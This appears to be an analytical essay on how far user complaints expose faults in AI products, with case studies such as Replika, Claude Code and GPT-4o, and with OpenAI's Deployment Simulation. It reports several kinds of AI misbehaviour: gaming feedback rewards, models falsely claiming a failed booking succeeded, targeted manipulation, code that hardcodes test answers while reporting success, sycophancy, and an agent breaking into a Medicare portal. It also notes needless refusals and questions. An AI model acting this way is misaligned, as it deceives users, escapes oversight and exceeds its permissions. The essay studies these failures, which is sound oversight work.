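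The best version was trained only on the answers that drew positive messages. Adding the negative ones made it worse, probably for the reason in the train example. Players also showed less frustration and asked to start again less often as the rounds went on. The researchers could be sure this fall in frustration was good news because they knew whether each game was won and had kept that information out of the training.

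### Training on live reactions

Meta has tried something similar on a much larger scale, using approval instead of complaints. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can give the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then rewarded a chatbot for replies that the model rated likely to get one, as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a randomised test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, a rise from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%.

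The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also started ending conversations, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the chatbot kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them and did not repeat its goodbyes, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

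The prediction model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias, but safety still got somewhat worse.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, directly on signs of user dissatisfaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects users' reactions, retrains the model and can release a new version about every five hours, provided it passes a set of tests. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. The second result makes the first more believable, since developers usually delete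 code that doesn't work.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the signal. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop, and the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the formula.

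The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem with simulated users. Some training tasks required the model to ask for missing details, and it then started asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added one penalty for unnecessary content and another for withholding an answer, including by refusing without good reason. They set the strength of each penalty by how often it agreed with human labels, and the needless questions became less common.

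### Why the alarm gets weaker

A company that trains a model on user complaints rewards it for drawing fewer of them. The model can do this by failing less often, by failing in a more agreeable way, or by hiding its failures, and the company can't tell from the complaint count which of these happened.

In the invented service, 200 of the 690 hostile conversations a day involve a failure. If training fixes half the failures, the total falls to 595. If training fixes no failures but makes users half as likely to turn hostile after one, the total falls to 590. The company would see almost the same drop in hostility in both cases, although the second model fails twice as often as the first.

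The second version also makes new faults harder to detect. If users are equally forgiving of a new fault, each affected conversation adds less to the hostile count, and the fault has to affect about 1,600 conversations in a day, rather than 830, to trigger the alarm.

Meta's experiment shows part of this happening with real people. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked their prediction model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions received. They found that replies likely to earn hearts were generally more helpful. But when they rewarded the chatbot heavily for hearts, it received more of them and became less helpful. A company that judged the three new versions by hearts alone would have chosen the least helpful one.

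The best evidence that models learn to conceal failures comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to please users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded. Other times it discouraged the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

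In another setting, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. It learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. User complaints would not have revealed the problem, because the 2% were pleased and the other users had nothing to complain about.

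The experiments show that training can produce deception without anyone intending it. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the situations so that deception would be rewarded, and the simulated users were cruder than real ones. The booking experiment depends on users being unable to see whether an agent has done what it reports, but real users often can't see this either. Cursor is more optimistic, arguing that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempt to game the reward "essentially becomes a bug report". That argument is convincing for code that doesn't run, but much less so for a false report that nobody checks.

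### Measures kept out of training

The usual reply is that a company can train on one measure and monitor another. This worked in the shape game, where the model never trained on the final result. It also worked at Cursor, which noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often the model edited code.

A second measure can check a model trained on user displeasure only if it doesn't depend on what the user believes. Suppose a company trains on thumbs-down ratings and monitors angry messages. If the model lies about booking a flight, a user who believes it will send neither, so both measures miss the lie. Checking the airline's records would catch it. For coding agents, the equivalent is running the tests and comparing the results with the agent's report.

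General safety tests can also miss the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave their manipulative models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and many scored about the same as before training. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all, because the tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered its manipulation.

The same researchers tried to stop the model from learning to manipulate people. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, changed the model's behaviour little but improved its test scores. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking experiment, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then talked more users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

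### Learning from what the complaint says

A different reply is to train on the content of a complaint instead of the displeasure. Learning that Sunday trains stop earlier makes the model more useful whether or not the man was annoyed. This removes some of the incentive to placate him, because the model is trained to improve its answer rather than his mood.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have a neat way to do this. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been one word. The researchers show the model the objection and ask how likely it would have been to write each part of its original answer had it known. For each word or punctuation mark, the training signal is

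log [P(word | conversation and objection) / P(word | conversation)].

Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and that of the comma after it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The signals are then +0.4 and −2.3, so the model learns to keep the "YES" and stop after it. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing, which reduces the damage from wrongly labelled messages.

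Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations with this method raised its score from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answer quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. An even smaller model gained more on both tests but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

These results, and others with newer models, are better than those of Liu and colleagues. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model write a new answer after reading each complaint, then trained it to prefer that answer to the one the user had criticised. Its WildBench score rose from 55.1 to 58.3. Training it towards answers that users had praised lowered the score to 44.0, perhaps because older and weaker ChatGPT models had written them.

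Meta's researchers used a similar method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, and their results depended heavily on filtering. Training on all the rewritten answers improved their model's win rate in simulated user judgments by only 2.5 points. Training only on the rewrites that a separate scoring model considered good improved it by 23.4 points. The filter was necessary largely because of poor feedback, including harmful requests and complaints that contradicted the user's original request. Filtering makes the method rely on an outside judge again, so the quality of the result is limited by the scoring model's accuracy.

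Some systems combine both kinds of signal. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores every reply +1, 0 or −1 based on the user's reaction, and also extracts a written hint when the user explains what should have happened, such as "you should have checked the file first". Its personal agents adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions, but the users were simulated. The scores still reward a model for avoiding complaints, so the hints reduce the problem but don't remove it.

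Users can also give malicious feedback. A user can object that an answer was too cautious, and the model will learn from that just as readily as it learns from a correction about trains. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to corrupt the model.

Most of these experiments measured whether training improved the answers, and none directly measured how much it made complaints a less reliable sign of failure. The shape game comes closest. As its model improved, even the selections that players rejected became more like a human's, so a complaint indicated a smaller mistake. A direct test would put the same known faults into a model before and after training on complaints and have people use both versions. If people objected to the faults less often after the training, the company would know how much of the fall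 in complaints to disregard.

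## Cases in which complaints exposed a fault, and cases in which they did not

Some incidents resemble such a test, because a fault reached the public and the developer or outside researchers later worked out what it was and who had noticed it first. In several incidents, users complained before the developer's tests found anything. In others, the users were content, or the model had no users.

### Replika's sexual advances, 2017–2023

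Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka. People use it as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner, but it kept making sexual advances to some users who wanted only a friend. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied the problem through reviews in Google's US app store.

The study collected 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and discarded the very short and very long ones. A sentiment classifier identified 35,105 negative reviews among the rest, and GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment. Human annotators read all 1,040 and rejected 240, which left 800.

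In 22% of the 800 reviews, the chatbot persisted in inappropriate behaviour, often after the user objected. In 13% it sent or requested unwanted photos, and 12% described flirtation that led to a request for payment. One reviewer had set the relationship to "brother" to prevent advances but still received them. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

Users seem to have noticed the problem first, since their complaints go back to the app's release in 2017. The study's timeline draws on company statements, news reports and a log of updates that users compiled, and does not include Luka's own tests. But users could also warn the company within the app by voting replies down. Some reviewers wrote that they did this repeatedly and the advances continued.

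The complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews in December 2022. (The paper's text gives the date as December 2023, but its data end in October 2023.) Replika's male avatars began offering erotic selfies that month, about three months after its female avatars did. Then, amid hostile press coverage, Italy's data protection agency banned Replika from using Italians' personal data. After reviewers had been describing the problem for about five years, Luka restricted erotic roleplay and other sexual features, and the complaints dropped sharply.

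The app's star rating would have been a poor way to find this fault, because even in the worst month about 97% of reviews were about other things. Finding it required someone to read the negative reviews. The figure of 800 is also a minimum, because the researchers saved money by dropping reviews longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), which excluded the most detailed complaints, and the sentiment classifier probably removed some complaints that users had phrased kindly.

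Razi says in Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* that Replika's sexual behaviour "isn't an anomaly or a malfunction" and probably came from training on users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. This is plausible, because Luka's chief executive had said that by August 2021 Replika ran on a model trained on user feedback. Users who enjoyed sexual conversations would have taught the model to start them with everyone. The reviews can't confirm this explanation, but the model failed whenever it propositioned a user who had chosen the "brother" setting, whatever the cause.

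### Anger at the repair

Luka's restrictions also displeased users. Namvarpour and colleagues call the removal of erotic roleplay controversial and cite earlier research on the distress people feel when a companion chatbot's behaviour changes. Luka removed the feature on purpose, so there was no malfunction for its tests to detect, and the people who noticed the change were those who missed the feature.

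Some of Replika's users had paid for a romantic partner, and for the adults among them, losing part of it was a real loss. The new version arguably failed these customers, but the model was doing what its developer now intended, so looking for a bug would have wasted an engineer's time.

Total complaints can rise after a repair like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app receives 300 complaints of harassment in a month. In the month after the repair, it receives 50, along with 600 from people who want the old behaviour back. The total has more than doubled, although harassment complaints have fallen by five sixths. Sorting the complaints by subject would show this.

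A change of tone can also make complaints hard to interpret. GPT-5 was more truthful than GPT-4o but less colloquial, and users who miss the old tone may complain as bitterly as users who were given a wrong answer.

### Claude's answers in August and September 2025

Between early August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes gave worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

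Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic at first found the reports hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The company's own checks did little to help, and according to The Decoder, it admitted that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

For most of August, the people complaining were right, but there were probably too few of them to stand out, which may be why their complaints took weeks to have an effect. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's announcement that one bug degraded "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The investigation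 began at about the time the faults grew.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that the company had found the causes by 12 September and considered the matter resolved on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic was changing its internal processes to prevent a repeat.

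Anthropic also said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Users who blamed the bad answers on cost-cutting were right that something had changed but, by the company's account, wrong about the cause. Engineers can use the symptoms a user describes and ignore the user's explanation for them.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes that made Anthropic's coding product worse in the spring of 2026 also reached users before the company understood their effects. Users complained for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic gives the date of each change and reports what its tests had shown.

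| Change | In effect | Tests before release | How the harm came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less intelligence, much less delay | Users said the product felt less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
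| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | No decline over several weeks of testing | Broader tests during the investigation |

Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort partly because some users had complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. The company correctly expected from its tests that the model would lose a little intelligence, but it misjudged how much users would mind. It then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people still left it on medium. Anthropic could have concluded from this behaviour alone that they were satisfied. It restored the higher default after more customers objected.

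The deletion bug is the best example of users finding something that testing missed. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, but an internal experiment and a change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Later, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Better automated review might have caught the bug before any user did.

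User complaints led only indirectly to the discovery about short messages. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is probably too small for any one user to notice. The company withdrew the instruction about short messages four days after introducing it.

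Public anger lagged behind the faults. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared in Fortune on 14 April. By then Anthropic had restored the higher reasoning effort and fixed the deletion bug, and it had not yet introduced the instruction to be brief. The latest version that day therefore had none of the three changes, although some people may still have been using older versions. A company that looked only for faults present on the day of the loudest complaints might have found none.

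Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. A developer who wrote only that Claude had become stupid would have added to the number of complaints but helped little with the diagnosis. The company reset its customers' usage limits and promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to test every change to the product's instructions on each model separately.

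### Code written to pass the tests

Anthropic had found an earlier coding fault without help from users. Programmers test code by comparing its output with known correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, sometimes wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer instead of calculating it. Such code passes the tests but may fail on any other input.

Anthropic's system card for the model, a safety report published with it, states that user testing did not identify this behaviour. It was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after the model had failed several times to find a general solution. Automated classifiers found it in records of the model's training, and Anthropic partly corrected it before launch. User testing before a launch isn't the same as complaints after one, but the testers had the same difficulty that customers would have, because the code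 seemed to work.

The system card for the Claude 4 models gives an example in which a user would have had little to complain about. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a function that calculates integrals, and deliberately put a wrong answer in one of the four tests. The model first wrote a correct solution, failed to find the cause of the one failing test, and then inserted the expected answers to all four. It reported that every test passed. Its summary mentioned "special cases for the test examples" only as one item in a list of features.

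Anthropic responded by changing its training tasks, monitoring training more closely, teaching human reviewers to recognise the behaviour and building new tests. On a set of difficult coding problems, a classifier caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating 44% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. That comparison overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had picked problems on which the old model tended to cheat. When it ran the solutions against tests that the models hadn't seen, the rates were closer, at 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13% for Claude Opus 4 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.

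A separate set of tasks was impossible to complete honestly. Even when instructed not to cheat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated 80% of the time, compared with 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4. All three models are long out of date. A developer who had given that instruction would have objected, but only after reading the code closely enough to find the inserted answers.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

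The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users' ratings initially favored the update, and complaints later exposed the problem.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, were the first to notice that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Its results were favourable, and OpenAI released the update based on them.

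Ratings had also helped to cause the fault. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

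OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's headline was *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The complaints and the A/B test results could conflict even if both were accurate. Average ratings rise if most people are slightly happier, even if a few are appalled. If one user in 10,000 is disturbed enough to publish an example, a test on 20,000 people would produce about two such posts, and a release to 100 million would produce about 10,000. Flattery is probably also easier to recognise in other people's conversations. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see other users getting the same praise.

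OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an extra testing phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to expert testers. The last change matters most here, because those testers had noticed something wrong before the public did.

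### The Medicare portal, June 2026

ChatGPT users could not have reported the breach of an Australian government website in June 2026, because the agent responsible wasn't working for a customer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed the sites during internal training and evaluation.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that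 runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI discovered the breach itself. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nothing in the published timeline suggests that anyone noticed it at the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it was reviewing its earlier runs because of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

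OpenAI took another 29 days to inform Services Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal was vulnerable. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

In late September, OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). The government set up its own task force and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, notes that researchers had also disclosed other incidents with OpenAI's agents.

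A customer would probably not have complained either. If one had given the same agent the same question about medical spending, the agent would have returned figures, perhaps better ones than the customer expected, and the customer would have had no reason to ask how it got them. Services Australia had good reason to object, but it was not a party to the conversation and could object only after it found out.

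### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who noticed first | Developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's advances | Users | Not in the study's timeline | About five years until Luka restricted sexual features |
| Removal of Replika's roleplay | Users | No malfunction to find | Deliberate change |
| Claude, 2025 | Users | Missed the faults | About a month for the longest documented bug |
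| Claude Code, 2026 | Users, for two of three changes | Missed or underestimated the harm | 4 to 34 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's classifiers | Found the fault | Partly corrected before launch |
| GPT-4o | Some expert testers | Mostly favourable | About five days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's later review | Found the breach after 54 days | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency |

Users were most helpful when they could see the fault in the answers and had something to compare them with. People who used Claude every day knew how well it had worked the week before. Replika's users could object to an unwanted advance without having used an earlier version. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had neither advantage, because the cheating was hidden in code that passed its tests and the model was new.

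The developers' tests failed for different reasons, and more complaints would have fixed only some of those failures. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it needed a person to notice the problem. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code constantly, but not in exactly the form the public got. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could find the breach in its own records once it checked them, which it could have done in June.

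The time between complaints and a change also varied widely. OpenAI needed only days because it was watching the GPT-4o release closely and could return to a previous version. Anthropic first had to separate several overlapping faults. Luka's delay had little to do with how clear the complaints were. They concerned a feature that also helped to sell subscriptions, and Luka changed it only after a regulator intervened.

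### What famous incidents cannot show about rates

Users were the first to notice most of the faults in the table, but this does not mean that users notice most faults. Incidents become famous when someone discovers and publicises them, and users do both when they complain, so faults that users notice are overrepresented among famous incidents.

Suppose AI products develop 100 serious faults in a year. Users complain about 40 of them, and 30 of those lead to a published explanation. The other 60 draw no complaints, but audits find five of them, and those are published too. In a collection of the 35 published cases, complaints would have exposed 30, or 86%, even though users complained about only 40% of all the faults. The collection would also omit the 55 faults that nobody discovered.

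False alarms are also mostly missing from the published cases, because a company has little reason to publish a postmortem about a week of angry messages that turned out to have no fault behind them. If users had also complained loudly on 160 occasions when nothing was wrong, only 40 of 200 waves of complaints would have indicated a real fault, a precision of 20%, yet the published cases would look the same. The anger over the removal of Replika's roleplay is a rare well-known example without a malfunction, and it became well known because the change itself was controversial.

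Even a large number of complaints doesn't show how common a fault is. Drexel University's summary of the Replika study says that "22% of users" experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries, but the figure is 22% of the 800 reviews that the researchers had selected for describing harassment. Dividing 800 by Replika's more than 10 million registered users would give less than one in 12,500, which is no more reliable, because most people never review an app and many who do write about other things. The true rate could be far higher.

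The collection also depends on which companies publish postmortems. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the explanations for most of these incidents, and a company that does not investigate its users' complaints, or does not report what it finds, will not appear here however often its models fail. The published reports often leave out the numbers needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic said in its announcement that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests, which could mean a few thousand or many millions.

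To measure how often complaints expose faults, a company has to look for faults in conversations and agent runs chosen without regard to complaints. OpenAI's review of its past agent runs came closer to this than the other investigations. Dividing the number of breaches it found by the number of runs it examined would give a breach rate, if the reviewers recognised every breach. But the rate would cover only internal agents, at least some of which ran without the usual safeguards, and customers' agents may behave better.

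## What companies measure and what their filters remove

Companies rarely publish how they look for faults between incidents, but two of their methods became public in 2026. A leak showed that Anthropic's coding product counts swear words and other angry phrases in users' messages, though the counter doesn't record what the model wrote. OpenAI described in a research paper how it replays old conversations with a new model and checks the replies, without recording how users react to them.

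### The swear-word counter in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Developers who read the exposed code found a pattern that searches every message for signs of frustration. Alex Kim (2026), an independent developer, published the pattern the same day.

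The pattern is a regular expression, or regex, a formula that tells a program which strings of characters to look for. It matches abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", single words such as "horrible" and "dumbass", and phrases such as "this sucks", "so frustrating" and "piece of junk". It matches "screw this" but not "fuck this", and "useless" only after an obscenity. It would therefore have missed both the man who called his chatbot a useless bloody machine and the woman who asked the garage three times for a weekend appointment.

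The pattern also matches messages from happy users. A commenter on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) pointed out that "wtf! It is working!" would count as negative, as would a remark that somebody else's code is awful. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to run proper sentiment analysis on its servers, which could also recognise frustration expressed politely or in other languages.

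Kim defends using a regex because it costs almost nothing to run, while having a language model read every message would be expensive. That trade is reasonable for charting changes over time, because a pattern that misses most frustrated users can still show a rise as long as it misses about the same share every week.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has given the best evidence of what Anthropic does with the matches. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes his public reply to Rahat Chowdhury, a developer who had found that the program silently logs a match as "is_negative: true" without changing its behaviour. Cherny wrote that this was "one of the signals we use" to tell whether people are having a good experience, and that the team puts it on a dashboard as the "f***s" chart.

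Kim went further in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, calling the signal a "product health metric" that shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Cherny's reply supports most of it, but Cherny didn't say whether Anthropic compares releases, how long it keeps the data or whether it links matches to accounts. The leak didn't include the code for Claude's desktop and web apps, according to an article on longform.social, so nobody outside the company knows whether those apps count swear words too.

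A yes-or-no flag can show that more people are swearing but not what went wrong. Chowdhury found that the program classifies the mood of Anthropic's own employees in more detail and asks them to share the transcript when they seem frustrated. This is much more useful for diagnosis. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it find the causes.

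The leaked code also shows that Anthropic measured one kind of failure directly. A comment dated 10 March 2026, which Kim quotes, describes failures in the step that condenses a long session so that the model can continue working. This step had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one of them. The failures were wasting about 250,000 model calls a day, so Anthropic made the program give up after three attempts. The software had logged each failure, so engineers could count them without waiting for users to complain.

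### The privacy objection

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, is more concerned with what happens to the result than with how the pattern works. She told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can move into other parts of a product in ways users don't expect or agree to. She says older internet platforms used small behavioural cues in this way to categorise people and decide what they saw.

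Kim's description offers a partial answer, since the flag doesn't change how the model responds. Some users also want Anthropic to count their swearing. One Slashdot commenter used words of frustration hoping the company would treat them as feedback. The flag also adds little to what Anthropic receives, because its models normally can't answer a message unless the company's servers process it.

These replies concern how the flag worked in the spring of 2026, while Bogen is worried about later uses. Other Slashdot commenters suggested that a company could use it to make its model more soothing and agreeable towards frustrated users so that they don't leave, or could treat too little frustration as a sign that it is spending too much on each customer. One commenter said the second already happens in other industries. There is no evidence that Anthropic does either, but the same flag would work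 for both.

Better monitoring would also make the privacy problem worse. To discount swearing by people who swear in every conversation, for example, a company needs a record of how often each person swears. As a compromise, Claude Code could keep that record on the user's computer, where it already does its searching, and send Anthropic only a note that a message was unusual for that person.

### Deployment Simulation

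OpenAI's method, called Deployment Simulation, looks for faults before any user has met the new model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live service.
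3. Have an automated audit search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the AI judges' instructions for recognising each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, use the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real figures.

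| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools had tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. For the other four kinds of misbehaviour in the table, the previous model's rate was a more accurate predictor than the simulation. Over all 20 kinds, the simulation came closer than the previous model's rate for 11, and the main statistical test showed no overall advantage. It did better where rates had changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases.

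The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content such as hate and harassment, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Models also have trouble telling the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both simulated and real conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of conventional tests.

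The first step cuts each conversation at the user's message, so no user reads the new reply or reacts to it, however many conversations OpenAI replays. Suppose the simulation picks the train passenger's second question. The new model may give the right Sunday time or repeat 23:40. A judge with a timetable could tell which, but nobody can know whether the passenger would have thanked the model or sworn at it.

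Anger at the old model does remain in the data. If the simulation picks the message in which the passenger swears, the new model has to answer someone the old model has annoyed, which is a good test of how it treats angry people. But a count of these messages would measure the old model's failures, so OpenAI can't use the simulation to predict how much frustration the new model will cause.

A language model could play the user and react to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates of how often the model misbehaves. This result doesn't show whether a simulated user would get angry at the same things as a real one.

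The method also misses rare faults. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably not contain it.

Coding agents are harder to replay, because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The imitation became hard to recognise when that model had access to the original code and to records of past responses. An AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

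### Conversations that the simulation leaves out

For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which developers use to build the models into their own products. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process.

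These exclusions remove many of the settings in which people use the models for work, even though none of them depends on a message's tone. Failures can be expensive in those settings, and users may react differently.

The comparison after release can't show how much these exclusions matter, because they apply to both the real and the simulated conversations. Even a perfect forecast would show only that OpenAI can predict its model's behaviour in the traffic it keeps.

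Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give some idea of how much the choice of conversations matters. They ran the simulation on about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. OpenAI reports an average error of a factor of 2.4, which is surprisingly good for data so different from recent ChatGPT traffic, where the average error was a factor of 1.75.

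For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, and about 3% of the sample was only a greeting. A sample can therefore be adequate for forecasting misbehaviour in ordinary chat but nearly useless for a kind of work that it hardly contains.

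### Blocked messages and ended conversations

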